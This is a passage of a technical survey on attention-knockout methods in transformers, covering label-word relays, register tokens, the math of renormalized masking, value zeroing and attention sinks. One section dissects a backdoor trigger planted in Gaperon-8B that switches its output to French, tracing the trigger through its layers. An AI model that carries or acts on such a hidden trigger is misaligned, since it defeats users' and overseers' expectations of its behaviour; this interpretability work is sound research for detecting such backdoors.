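They compared the blocked run's output with the normal run's in two ways. *Label loyalty* measures how often the model still chooses the same label. *Word loyalty* measures the overlap between the five most likely next words in each run (the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both lists). Word loyalty can reveal changes that label loyalty misses. For one news article, the model chose "World" both with and without the block, but the two top-five lists had no words in common. The normal run's list included "World", "Technology"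 and "Politics", while the blocked run's list was a line break, an end-of-text marker, "The", "Google" and "A".

Isolating the label words in the first five layers had by far the largest effect on both measures. Isolating them in the last five layers, or isolating random words instead, made little difference. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA-33B, a much larger model, when they replaced the sentiment labels with "A" and "B" and gave eight examples per class.

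The comparison with random words is good evidence that label words in particular collect information. The comparison with the last five layers is weaker evidence, because a block there would do little even if label words collected information throughout the network. Information that a label word collects in the final layer can't reach the last position, just as C4 leads nowhere in the small model, and information collected shortly before that has only a few layers left in which to move. However, Wang and colleagues also blocked more of the top layers, and the effect remained negligible, which makes the result more convincing.

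For the passing-on step, they measured a correlation instead of using a knockout. In deep layers, the attention weights from the last position to the label words predicted the model's choice quite well, scoring nearly 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But such weights don't prove that the model needs the connection. In a more direct test, they replaced the examples with stored vectors from the label words. The model ran about 1.8 times as fast, with only a small loss of performance, so the label vectors must contain most of what the model needs from the examples.

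### Register tokens in a path-finding model

Some relay tokens do more than hold information from a single source. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a model with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. Each prompt lists the connections of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and the model must write the path from the root to the goal. It was correct on 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

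The model works backwards from the goal. The first layer combines the two ends of each connection, and each later layer can climb one level of the tree at the last position. Six layers therefore allow at most five steps. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at positions that Brinkmann and colleagues call *register tokens*. These are commas, or tokens whose content the model has already copied elsewhere. At the last position, the model then joins the partial paths from the registers to the path it has built there.

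To find out which registers mattered for a given tree, Brinkmann and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to register tokens in the last two layers. They blocked two layers instead of one to avoid leakage. Blocking these layers fits how the model works, because the registers build up their partial paths over the first four layers and attending to them earlier would pick up incomplete paths. Information could still leak if another token read from a register in layer 5 and passed it to the last position in layer 6.

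They used the knockout only to pick out relevant registers, and measured the registers' importance with activation patching, replacing their vectors after layer 4 with vectors from a different tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little on paths of five, and a clear effect on longer ones. The registers therefore matter only when the last position runs out of layers. In those cases the model can also guess by favouring the current node's children that have children of their own.

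The registers first act at tokens that come before the goal in the prompt, where the causal mask prevents them from attending to it. Blocking attention between the goal and the last position would therefore not have revealed them, and neither would searching for relays only among tokens that can attend to a chosen source.

### Blocking a trigger layer by layer

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* applies cumulative blocking to the 32-layer model Gaperon-8B. During training, the model's developers planted a trigger, a three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) that makes the model switch from English to French. The study measures the switch as the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. The median difference was +5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

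The researchers zeroed the stored keys and values of the trigger tokens in three ways: in one layer at a time, from the bottom layer upwards, and from the top layer downwards. They number the layers from 0 to 31. The results were:

- Among single layers, 0 and 17 were critical.
- A block starting at layer 0 kept the model in English however many further layers it covered.
- A block on only the late layers had no effect. As the researchers extended it downwards, the French signal weakened gradually until they reached layer 17.

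This resembles the case where the model needs two separate reads. The upward block succeeds at once because it starts at a critical layer, so extending it adds little information. The downward block is more useful because it shows that the model no longer needs to read the trigger tokens in the late layers.

Another experiment supports this. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the vectors at the first eight trigger tokens had almost no effect, but corrupting the ninth, which is also the last position of the prompt, removed the switch. By then all the trigger information needed for the switch had reached the last position.

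The role of the two critical layers is less certain. Activation patching suggests that the trigger information gathers at the last position mainly in layers 3 to 7. Layer 0 may matter because the tokens of each Latin word have to combine first, and zeroing all the trigger tokens would also prevent them from attending to one another. The model is sensitive to the order of tokens within words, since it preferred French in 98% of triggered prompts but in only 12% when the nine trigger tokens were scrambled. Most rearrangements of the three whole words still worked at least 96% of the time.

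The researchers say that layer 17's role is unclear. Patching its attention output restored 22% of the switch on average, with large variation between prompts, and removing that output didn't reliably stop the switch. Part of the effect may come from the intervention itself, because a zeroed key still takes up attention weight.

### Choosing the width of a window

Wider windows leave fewer direct paths open, but they also make it harder to tell in which layers each transfer happens. Suppose the last position of a 48-layer model reads the relation only in layer 12 and the subject only in layer 28. Nine-layer windows produce two separate drops, one for windows centred on layers 8 to 16 and one for windows centred on layers 24 to 32. With 21-layer windows, the drops run from layer 2 to 22 and from layer 18 to 38, so they overlap even though the transfers are 16 layers apart.

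A window of a given width also covers a larger share of a shallower model, so 21 layers make up 44% of GPT-2 XL but 75% of GPT-J. Every full 21-layer window in GPT-J includes layers 8 to 21, so comparing these windows can't show where in that range a transfer happens. Geva and colleagues still saw two peaks at this width, but the narrower windows provide most of the evidence about the order of transfers.

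A wider window also disturbs the model more. Blocking one source token from one target in GPT-2 XL removes 225 attention weights with a nine-layer window and 525 with a 21-layer window. Closing relays removes many more, because the block must then cover every token that might collect the information. The model may also use those connections for ordinary tasks such as working out the grammar. In Laya, blocking attention from the names to their descriptions in layers 14 to 17 lowered accuracy on the original questions from 90.3% to 89.7%. The same block in all 28 layers lowered it to 87.8%. The difference between the two blocks is small, about six questions out of 320, but the model didn't need these edges to follow the names.

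## What happens to the blocked attention weight

Each row of attention weights must sum to one, so blocking some positions shifts their weight to the positions that are still open. Part of the measured effect can come from the target position receiving more from those open positions, rather than from losing the information at the source.

### The change in one head's output

Take a single head and a single target position, and write $A_j$ for the weight that the target gives to position $j$ in the normal run. Suppose the blocked positions hold a total weight of $m$. Adding minus infinity to their scores removes their terms from the denominator of the softmax, which shrinks to $1-m$ times its old size. The numerators of the other positions stay the same, so each remaining weight becomes

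$$A_j' = \frac{A_j}{1-m}$$

The remaining weights all grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them don't change. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) derive this rescaling in *WISH*, which presents a method for finding the attention heads that a vision-language model uses to write each word of a caption.

The head's output $z$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Let $\mu_B$ be the weighted mean of the blocked values and $\mu_R$ the weighted mean of the remaining ones. In the normal run,

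$$z = m\,\mu_B + (1-m)\,\mu_R$$

After the knockout the output is just $\mu_R$, so it has changed by

$$\mu_R - z = m\,(\mu_R - \mu_B)$$

If we delete the blocked positions' contributions but leave the other weights unchanged, the output becomes $(1-m)\,\mu_R$, a change of $-m\,\mu_B$.

The two results differ by $m\,\mu_R$. This difference comes entirely from the unblocked positions, which now get more of the head's attention. It counts towards the effect of the knockout even though it isn't information lost from the source.

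Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) obtain the same two expressions in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, a study of how many tokens a model needs to attend to. *SpargeAttention2* (2026), which skips some positions to reduce computation, splits the resulting error into a dropped part and a renormalization part.

The formulas are exact in the first blocked layer. In later layers of a window, the head receives vectors that the knockout has already changed, so its weights and values also differ from those of the normal run.

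### A worked example

Suppose a head at the last position gives a weight of 0.70 to the first token of the prompt, 0.20 to the subject and 0.10 to the relation. For simplicity, let each value be a single number: 0 for the first token, 5 for the subject and 1 for the relation. The head's normal output is 0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 × 1 = 1.1.

| Blocked position | Remaining weights | Output after knockout | Output after deletion alone |
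|---|---|---|---|
| none | first 0.70, subject 0.20, relation 0.10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| subject | first 0.875, relation 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| first token | subject 0.667, relation 0.333 | 3.67 | 1.1 |
| relation | first 0.778, subject 0.222 | 1.11 | 1.0 |

Blocking attention to the subject has nearly the same effect whether the freed weight is redistributed to other tokens or discarded, because most of the redistributed weight goes to the first token, which carries no useful information.

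The first token contributed nothing to the output, so deleting it leaves the output at 1.1. The knockout more than triples the output because the head now puts much more weight on the subject. If this ruined the prediction, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model needed information from the first token. The example is realistic because the first token in language models often receives a lot of attention weight but has a small value vector, for reasons the next section explains.

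Blocking the relation, by contrast, understates its contribution. The relation supplied 0.1 of the output, but the knockout changes the output by only 0.01, because the relation's value of 1 is close to the mean of the other two values (1.11). A knockout measures how much a source differs from the other positions the head attends to, so it can miss a source whose content is similar to theirs.

Running the mask and the deletion on the same prompts helps separate the two effects. If the model still gives the answer with the deletion but not with the mask, the extra weight on the remaining positions probably caused the model to lose the answer.

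### When the redistribution matters most

The rescaling factor $1/(1-m)$ is harmless when the blocked weight $m$ is small. It is 1.25 for $m = 0.2$ and 3.3 for $m = 0.7$, but 20 for $m = 0.95$ and 100 for $m = 0.99$. In the last two cases, the head's output after the knockout consists of values that together had only 5% and 1% of the attention weight before it.

With vectors instead of single numbers, the knockout changes the head's output more than deletion does whenever $\mu_B - \mu_R$ is longer than $\mu_B$. This is always true when $\mu_B$ is zero and $\mu_R$ is not. If the two means are similar, the knockout changes the output less than deletion does. If all positions have the same value, the knockout changes nothing, while deletion removes a fraction $m$ of the output.

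Mudarisov and colleagues also point out that if every value contains the same constant vector, such as the learned bias that GPT-2 adds to each value, deletion removes part of that constant from the head's output. A knockout keeps all of it because the remaining weights still sum to one. If we add 10 to all three values in the example, the normal output is 11.1. Blocking the subject with a mask still lowers the output by 0.975, but the drop from deletion grows from 1.0 to 3.0, although the subject is no more informative than before.

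Missing weight can also affect a model's performance. Mudarisov and colleagues kept only the tokens with the highest attention weights, separately for every head, layer and target. They measured how many tokens a model needed to stay close to its normal performance on tests, including one that hides a relevant fact in up to about 4,000 tokens of background text. Scaling the kept weights back up could substantially reduce that number, although the benefit varied between models. Part of the damage from deletion therefore came from the lower total weight rather than the missing tokens. Rescaling may not be the safer choice in a knockout, however, because a knockout often blocks tokens that hold a lot of weight, whereas Mudarisov and colleagues discarded the tokens with the least.

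Moving attention weight to other positions can evidently change what a model writes. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* describes methods that deliberately shift weight from certain text tokens to image tokens, which makes vision-language models less likely to describe things that aren't in the picture.

Some models, such as gpt-oss, add an extra term to the softmax denominator. This term receives part of the freed weight, as the first token does in the example.

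A researcher can also influence where the freed weight goes by choosing which positions to leave open. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) disables an attention module's normal function by letting each token attend only to itself and the first token. The paper notes that this amounts to knocking out all other tokens, but its stated reason for the design is to keep the model working in a fairly normal range. In the example, blocking both the subject and the relation moves all the weight to the first token and gives an output of 0, the same as deletion.

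A result from Geva and colleagues also suggests that attention weight on the first token carries little content. When they let GPT-2's last position attend only to the first token, the share of prompts in which attention extracted the answer fell from 68.2% to 0%.

### Masking, zeroing and replacing

Besides masking the scores, researchers can set the weights to zero after the softmax, set the source's value vectors to zero, or replace those vectors with an average over many texts. Each choice keeps different things fixed, and each can put the head into a state that it wouldn't normally reach. Here $\bar v$ stands for the average value:

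| Intervention | What stays fixed | Head's output | Unnatural state |
|---|---|---|---|
| mask the scores | all values, and the ratios between the remaining weights | $\mu_R$ | positions that the head almost ignored can get large weights |
| zero the weights after the softmax | all values and all other weights | $(1-m)\mu_R$ | the weights sum to less than one |
| zero the source's values | all weights and all other values | $(1-m)\mu_R$ | the source has a value that it may never have in real text |
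| replace the source's values with an average | all weights and all other values | $(1-m)\mu_R + m\bar v$ | the average may match no real token, or may not fit the key that attracted the weight |

For a single target, zeroing the weights and zeroing the values give the same output, because in both cases the product of weight and value becomes zero. But each weight applies to only one source and one target, while every position that attends to the source uses the same value vector. Zeroing that vector therefore affects all of those positions, unless the code makes the change for one target only.

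Replacing values with an average answers a narrower question, because it removes only what is specific to this subject and keeps what subjects have in common. If the average value at subject positions is 3, replacing the subject's value with it gives an output of 0.7 in the example. If the first token has the same value in every text, replacing that value with its average changes nothing.

A knockout can be seen as replacing each blocked value with an average. If we keep all the weights and replace each blocked value with $\mu_R$, the output is $(1-m)\mu_R + m\mu_R = \mu_R$, the same as with the mask. This average is taken over the other positions in the same prompt, whereas the usual mean replacement uses an average over similar positions in other prompts.

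Studies of whole attention heads give some idea of how much the choice between zeros and averages matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The average drop in score was 40.6 with zeros and 36.3 with averages. This difference is smaller than the variation between samples, which was about 6.

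*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found less agreement in two smaller Llama models. When the researchers kept a selected group of heads and ablated all the others, results varied more with zeros than with averages. Results were more stable when they ablated the selected heads instead. Neither paper tests replacing the values of single positions, which may disrupt the model more or less than replacing a head's output.

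A paper's wording doesn't always show which intervention it used. Geva and colleagues describe their method as "zeroing-out" the attention edges, but their formula adds minus infinity inside the softmax. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) writes its masks outside the softmax to simplify the presentation, although its experiments apply them inside. Its appendix shows that the two versions agree after rescaling.

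One formula in that appendix multiplies the scores by a mask of ones and zeros. Code that implemented this literally would set the blocked scores to 0 instead of minus infinity, so those positions would still receive some weight. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by stating that it adds minus infinity before the softmax and that the remaining weights are renormalized.

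*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* zeroes the stored keys along with the values. This can raise or lower the source position's attention weight, and every other weight in the row then changes in the opposite direction.

### Does value zeroing have the same blocking effect?

In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues apply value zeroing to one layer at a time. To measure how much token $i$ relies on token $j$, they set the value vector of token $j$ to zero in all heads while computing the new vector for token $i$. They then take the cosine distance between this vector and the normal one, both taken after the layer's MLP and normalization.

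The experiment does not remove the token's whole input vector because this would also change its query and key, and the comparison would then involve two different attention patterns.

One test of value zeroing used about 2,100 sentences in which one word determines the right form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, the plural "pictures" calls for "do" instead of "does". The verb was hidden, and each method was judged by how strongly it connected the hidden position to the deciding word in BERT. Value zeroing connected them more strongly than the other methods tested, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) later applied value zeroing to GPT-2, a decoder model, as well as BERT, along with a variant that replaces the values instead of zeroing them.

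Under both a knockout and value zeroing, the target receives nothing from the source's value, so Geva and colleagues are right in this respect that the two have the same blocking effect. The head's output still differs, because the mask gives $\mu_R$ and value zeroing gives $(1-m)\mu_R$. These outputs are close when the source holds little weight or when the remaining values are small on average. In the example, blocking the subject meets the second condition, and the output is 0.125 with the mask and 0.1 with value zeroing. Blocking the first token meets neither condition, and the outputs are 3.67 and 1.1.

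Value zeroing also lets the source influence the target through its key, which still determines how much weight the source takes from the other positions. Suppose that another subject matches the query better and gets a weight of 0.60 instead of 0.20, while the first token and the relation keep their ratio of seven to one. With the subject's value at zero, the output is now 0.05 instead of 0.1, so it still depends on which subject the prompt contains. With a mask, the output is 0.125 for both subjects, because the mask removes all of the source's direct influence on the head's output.

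The statement is a reasonable approximation for many source tokens, but the equivalence doesn't hold in general. It is least reliable for tokens that receive a lot of attention.

### Estimating a knockout from gradients

Testing every head separately requires a new computation for each head and each predicted word, so Wahba and colleagues use gradients to estimate the effect of blocking. Their formula separates the effect of removing the source from the effect of redistributing its attention weight.

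Let $\Delta$ be the drop in the predicted word's logit when one head can't read the blocked positions. Let $G_k$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to the weight on position $k$, which measures how fast the logit rises as that weight increases. If the logit changed at a constant rate, then

$$\Delta \approx \underbrace{\sum_{j \in B} A_j G_j}_{\text{removed attention}} - \underbrace{\frac{m}{1-m} \sum_{k \in R} A_k G_k}_{\text{redistributed attention}}$$

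where $B$ contains the blocked positions and $R$ the remaining ones. With $\bar G = \sum_k A_k G_k$, the average gradient over the whole row, the two terms combine into

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in B} A_j \,(G_j - \bar G)}{1-m}$$

Subtracting $\bar G$ accounts for the weight that moves from one position to the others, and the denominator accounts for the rescaling. The term $A_j(G_j - \bar G)$ is also the gradient of the logit with respect to the pre-softmax score of position $j$.

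Suppose that the logit in the worked example equals the head's output. The gradients are then the values, and $\bar G$ is 1.1. Blocking the subject removes its contribution of 1.0 and adds 0.025 through redistribution, so the logit drops by 0.975, from 1.1 to 0.125. The first token contributes nothing, so blocking it only redistributes its attention, which raises the logit by 2.57. An estimate without the redistribution term would predict no change in this case.

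The estimate is exact here because the logit is a linear function of the weights. In a real model, the layer's MLP and normalization are nonlinear, so the estimate can be wrong even though the rescaling is exact.

Wahba and colleagues checked it against exact knockouts in six vision-language models, using 924 to 1,137 object words per model from captions the models had written. For each word, they blocked one head at a time from attending to selected image tokens, recomputed that layer, and projected its output onto the vocabulary to get the word's logit. They selected only image tokens whose removal should lower the logit, because the effects of tokens that support the word and tokens that count against it could otherwise cancel out.

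The median rank correlation between the estimated and measured drops was at least 0.999 in every model, and the tenth percentile across words was at least 0.988. The two rankings shared 88 to 92% of their top heads.

For a single word, exact knockouts took 1.4 to 1.5 times as long as the estimate. In batches of 1,024 words, they took 10.7 to 12.7 times as long.

This agreement applies to one head and to the logit at that head's own layer. The standard knockout blocks all heads in several layers and measures the final output, so the gradients of the normal run have to predict a much larger change.

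Another test by Wahba and colleagues shows how much it matters where the drop is measured. They built heatmaps from the top-ranked heads and measured how well these overlapped with the object in the image. Replacing the estimate with exact drops at the head's own layer changed the overlap by only 0.06 points. Ranking heads by the exact drop in the final log-probability lowered it by 7.8 to 16.1 points, depending on which image tokens they blocked.

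### A robot policy in which masking and zeroing disagree

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, compared masking, value zeroing and replacement on the same token in π0.5, the robot-control model from the earlier prefill experiment. The model plans 50 actions at a time, starting from random noise and refining the plan in ten steps. Its input starts with a beginning-of-sequence token. In 12 of the 18 layers, the action tokens give this token more attention weight than all the image tokens combined, and more than all the language tokens combined.

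The token's value vectors are short. In layer 1 it receives 78% of the attention on average, but its value vector has a length of only 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. It therefore resembles the first token of the worked example, for which masking had a far larger effect than zeroing the value.

| Change to the token | Median change in the planned actions (15 starting states) | Successful episodes (out of 250) |
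|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 107 |
| mask | 0.036 | 116 |
| value set to zero | 0.238 | 140 |
| value copied from another observation | 0.003 | 107 |

In all 15 starting states, zeroing the value changed the final actions more than masking did, which is the opposite of what the example would suggest.

Zheng and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that the other tokens, with their increased weights, replace what the beginning-of-sequence token had supplied. If they did, $m\mu_R$ would be close to $m\mu_B$ in the notation used above, and the mask would hardly change the output of attention. Zheng and colleagues computed the immediate change in each layer from the vectors of the normal run. The average change had a length of 5.67 for masking and 2.96 for zeroing, so masking disturbed the attention output almost twice as much.

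The average leaves out cases where some head gave nearly all its attention weight to the token, because the rescaling becomes numerically unstable there. This excluded 2.8% of all cases, but about half of the cases in layer 1, where the token receives the most attention. The average also measures each layer separately, whereas the final actions depend on all 18 layers and ten rounds of refinement.

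The size of the local change did not predict the final effect well, so its direction probably matters more. The mask replaces the token's value with a mixture of other real values, which may disrupt later layers less than a missing constant does. The experiments don't test this explanation.

Replacing the token's value with its value from another observation changed almost nothing, so the value must be nearly interchangeable between observations. Zeroing it had a large effect because it removed this shared vector, not information about the scene.

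A large effect on the actions also doesn't mean the model needed the token to succeed. Zeroing the token's value raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points in one run and 6.0 in a second, and Zheng and colleagues don't know why. Masking the token raised the rate by 3.6 points, which is within the range of chance. The unmodified model's number of successes varied between 107 and 114 from run to run.

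They also edited the action tokens. The model succeeded 113 times without any edit, 121 times with the first and last action tokens masked, and 120 times with those tokens' values zeroed, even though zeroing moved the executed actions about twice as far as masking did. Copying the directions of two other action tokens' values from another observation moved the executed actions less than either of those edits, but successes fell to 42.

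## Blocking the first token and other attention sinks

In most language models, one token, usually the first in the text, receives far more attention than its content can explain. Researchers call this token an *attention sink*. Blocking it can damage a prediction even if the token has nothing to do with the answer. Many factual prompts start with their subject, so knocking out the subject often blocks the sink as well.

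### Why heads attend to a token they don't use

An attention head responds to particular kinds of content, and many texts contain none of it. The head's weights must still sum to one, so during training, models learn to put the spare weight on a token with a very short value vector, where it adds almost nothing to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* defines a sink as a token that gets heavy attention despite having little content. It also cites a finding that the first token gets the largest weight in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other common models.

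The first token suits the role of attention sink because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it. The first token can attend only to itself, so it can't hold information about the rest of the text. Many models use the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every text. The vectors at that position are then identical for all prompts, so blocking attention to it can't remove a fact about the subject.

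Blocking it can still do damage, because the sink controls how strongly a head acts. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, write the head's output as

$$z \approx (1 - A_0) \sum_{j \ge 1} \tilde{A}_j v_j$$

Here $A_0$ is the weight on the first token, whose value they treat as zero, and $\tilde{A}_j$ are the weights on the other tokens, scaled up to sum to one. The factor $1 - A_0$ scales the head's output. When a head has nothing useful to add, it puts most of its weight on the first token, which keeps its output small. Blocking that token sets $A_0$ to zero and raises the factor to one. If the head had 83% of its weight on the first token, its output becomes almost six times as large.

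In 2023, Xiao and colleagues tried to save memory in long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens in the cache. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude once the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping four initial tokens in the cache fixed the problem. Dropping a token from the cache stops all later positions from reading it in every head and layer, so this is a much larger intervention than a knockout with one target position and a window of layers.

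Removing the heads that mostly attend to the sink can be far less harmful than blocking attention to the sink. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the BOS token can be important to the whole model even when some of these heads are expendable. Attending to the sink keeps a head's output small, so removing the head takes little away, but blocking its attention to the sink makes the output large.

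The sink's value vector sometimes matters, however. Fu and colleagues set the first token's value to zero in every head and tested two models on nine benchmarks. They call the loss negligible, which is fair for Qwen3-14B, whose average score fell from 66.9 to 65.9. Qwen3-8B's average fell from 70.4 to 64.1, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 75.4 to 50.3. When they zeroed the value only in heads that gave the first token more than 75% of their attention, neither model's average fell. The loss evidently comes from zeroing the value in heads that give the first token less attention.

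*BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the model's output. A sink later in the text could do that, but in a causal model, a BOS token at the start can supply only the same value vectors for every prompt, although the amount of attention it gets still varies.

### The first-position tests in the 2023 study

Geva and colleagues found that blocking the last position from attending to the first one usually caused a substantial drop, whichever token was there. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains why the token's identity matters so little in GPT-2-style models. It traces the sink to a learned bias in the queries, the first MLP's effect on the position encoding, and the structure of the key matrix. GPT-J has no query biases and encodes position differently, so its sink must arise in another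 way. The paper also reports that models lacking any one of these components still form sinks.

To measure the effect, Geva and colleagues repeated their main knockout but always left the first position open:

| Tokens that the last position can't read | Drop when the block can include the first position | Drop when the first position stays open |
|---|---|---|
| subject, at the peak | up to 60% | up to 40% |
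| non-subject tokens, layers 5–20 of GPT-J | about 20% | under 5% |

Both models still showed separate peaks for the relation and the subject, so the order of the two stages doesn't depend on the sink, but the size of the effects does. Most of the non-subject effect across layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J came from the first position.

The extraction experiment supports the same conclusion. When the last position could read only the first position, the extraction rate, which is the share of prompts for which attention extracted the answer, fell to zero in both GPT-2 and GPT-J. When the last position could read only itself, the rate was 32.9% in GPT-2 and 24.8% in GPT-J. When it could read only the subject's last token, the rates were 23.5% and 31.3%. The first position therefore strongly affects the prediction but doesn't supply the answer, as expected of an attention sink.

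### When the subject comes first

In "Beats Music is owned by", the token "Beats" is both part of the subject and the likely sink. Blocking the subject therefore removes both information about the company and the position where heads put spare attention weight. Leaving "Beats" open restores the sink but lets the last position read part of the name. The difference between 60% and 40% therefore includes both effects, and 40% may be too low an estimate of the subject's effect.

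In the test that left a single subject token open, GPT-2 typically showed a drop of 50 to 100% when that token was the subject's first. In a prompt that starts with the subject, this is the same intervention as blocking the subject and leaving the first position open. The study doesn't reconcile this range with the 40%, which is the peak of an average over all prompts. In both results, though, the model clearly depends on the subject even when the sink is available.

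The cleanest evidence comes from prompts such as "The headquarter of WWE is in", where the sink is "The". Blocking attention to "WWE" leaves attention to the sink intact, so the late subject effect in these prompts can't come from blocking the sink. The confound instead affects the result for the relation, because the non-subject tokens include the first token.

A BOS token would have avoided the problem by giving the sink its own position. The prompts almost certainly had none, since the paper doesn't mention one and sorts prompts by whether the subject is in the first position, which a BOS token would have occupied.

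The effect of adding or removing a BOS token depends on how the model was trained. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that if a model was always trained with a BOS token first, removing the token at test time removes the sink. If a model was trained without one, the sink still forms on the first token but is slightly weaker. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) also reports sinks in models without a BOS token. The safest choice is to keep the format used in training. For a model without a BOS token, a neutral opening such as "Fact:" can serve as the sink, and the knockout can leave attention to it unblocked.

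Other tokens can be sinks too, including punctuation and words with little content. These are harder to interpret than the first token because they can attend to earlier text. Fu and colleagues point out that punctuation often gathers information from the words before it. A comma could therefore be a sink, a relay token or both, and a drop after blocking it wouldn't show which. Fu and colleagues suggest identifying sinks as tokens with both a high attention weight and a short value vector.

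### An ablation that keeps the sink open

*How Language Models Process Negation* deliberately leaves attention to the sink unblocked. The study tested six models of roughly 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in a pair might start "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the other would replace "indeed" with "not". A model passed the negated version if it gave a higher logit to an answer like "dog" than to "frog". The models passed 92 to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45 to 58% of the negated ones.

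The researchers suspected that attention in late layers promotes words associated with "amphibian", whether or not "not" comes before it. They therefore let the last position attend only to the first token and itself, from a chosen layer up to the top of the network. They tried every starting layer and reported the best:

| Model | Attention on first and current token | Negated prompts passed, normal run | Negated prompts passed, ablated | Ablated from layer |
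|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 79.5% | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 | 68.0% | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |
| Qwen3 | 70.3% | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma-2 | 67.9% | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 78.0% | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo-2 | 63.9% | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |

The gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best layer on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy. But accuracy improved in all six models, and the best starting layer was always in the upper half of the network. When the ablation started there, accuracy on positive prompts was close to normal, so the blocked attention had mainly been hurting the negated prompts.

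A narrower version of the ablation shows that not all attention in the upper half is harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers applied it to a sliding window of layers and kept the attention weights in all other layers at their normal values. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the window was around layer 14, rose when it was around layer 17, and hardly changed in much later layers. Attention apparently moves information about the negated phrase to the last position around layer 14 and moves the misleading association there a few layers later. Path patching also pointed to the middle layers.

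The researchers call this "Attention Sink" ablation. They cite the first column of figures in the table as evidence that it keeps the model in a fairly normal range. The last position already gives 63.9 to 79.5% of its attention to these two tokens, so restricting its attention to them should be a fairly mild change.

Fu and colleagues' formula gives this argument some support. When the sink is available, a head that loses its usual sources can shift most of its attention weight to the sink and output little. Without a sink, it would have to pass on something at full strength.

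However, the average doesn't show what happens in the heads that matter most. A head that attends to the negated phrase might give it 95% of its weight, leaving 4% for the first token and 1% for the current one. The ablation would raise these shares to 80% and 20%, so the current token would contribute twenty times as much as before, putting the head far from its normal state. The study also reports only the sum of the two tokens' attention, although the current token isn't a sink and may have a long value vector.

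The researchers also didn't test what happens without the sink. The obvious comparison would let the last position attend only to itself in the same layers. Instead, they compared their method with vocabulary projection at an intermediate layer, which helped less in every model, raising accuracy to between 53.6 and 61.6%. Projection skips the later MLPs as well as the later attention, so this comparison can't show that leaving the sink open was what helped. The near-normal accuracy on positive prompts is better evidence that the model still works, although the test only compares the logits of two answers.

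### Learned sinks and gated attention

Some recent models have another way to let a head output almost nothing, which changes what a knockout does. For example, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4 add a *learned sink*, an extra term in the softmax denominator. This term has no value vector, so if a knockout blocks every real token, the head outputs zero instead of dividing by zero.

*Gated attention* is the other approach. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's output by a gate, a set of numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the target position's own vector $x_i$:

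$$o_i = \sigma(x_i W_g) \odot \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. The gate's average value was 0.116, so it blocked most of what the heads would have passed on. The first token's share fell this far only when each head had its own gate and the gate depended on the input. With one gate shared by all heads, the first token still got 30.1% of the attention, and with a fixed gate it got 36.4%.

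Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 use gated attention. Kimi K3 uses it in 24 of its 93 layers, according to Rizwan and colleagues. The other 69 use linear attention, which has no softmax weights to block.

The gate acts after the softmax, so the attention weights on real tokens still sum to one. With no sink to absorb the blocked weight, a knockout moves all of it to other real tokens. The gate can't compensate in the first blocked layer, because it depends on a vector that the knockout hasn't changed yet.

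The example head from the previous section shows the difference. It gave weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to the first token, the subject and the relation, whose values were 0, 5 and 1. Now suppose that a learned sink takes the 0.70 instead of the first token. In a gated version, the subject and the relation share all the weight two to one, and the gate is 0.3. All three heads have the same normal output:

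| Type of head | Normal output | Subject blocked | First token blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, first token as sink | 1.1 | 0.125 | 3.67 |
| learned sink | 1.1 | 0.125 | 1.1 |
| gated | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Blocking the first token no longer matters in the two newer designs. But blocking the subject makes the gated head pass on three times as much of the relation as it normally does, compared with 1.25 times in the other two heads. Gating can therefore worsen redistribution among tokens other than the first.

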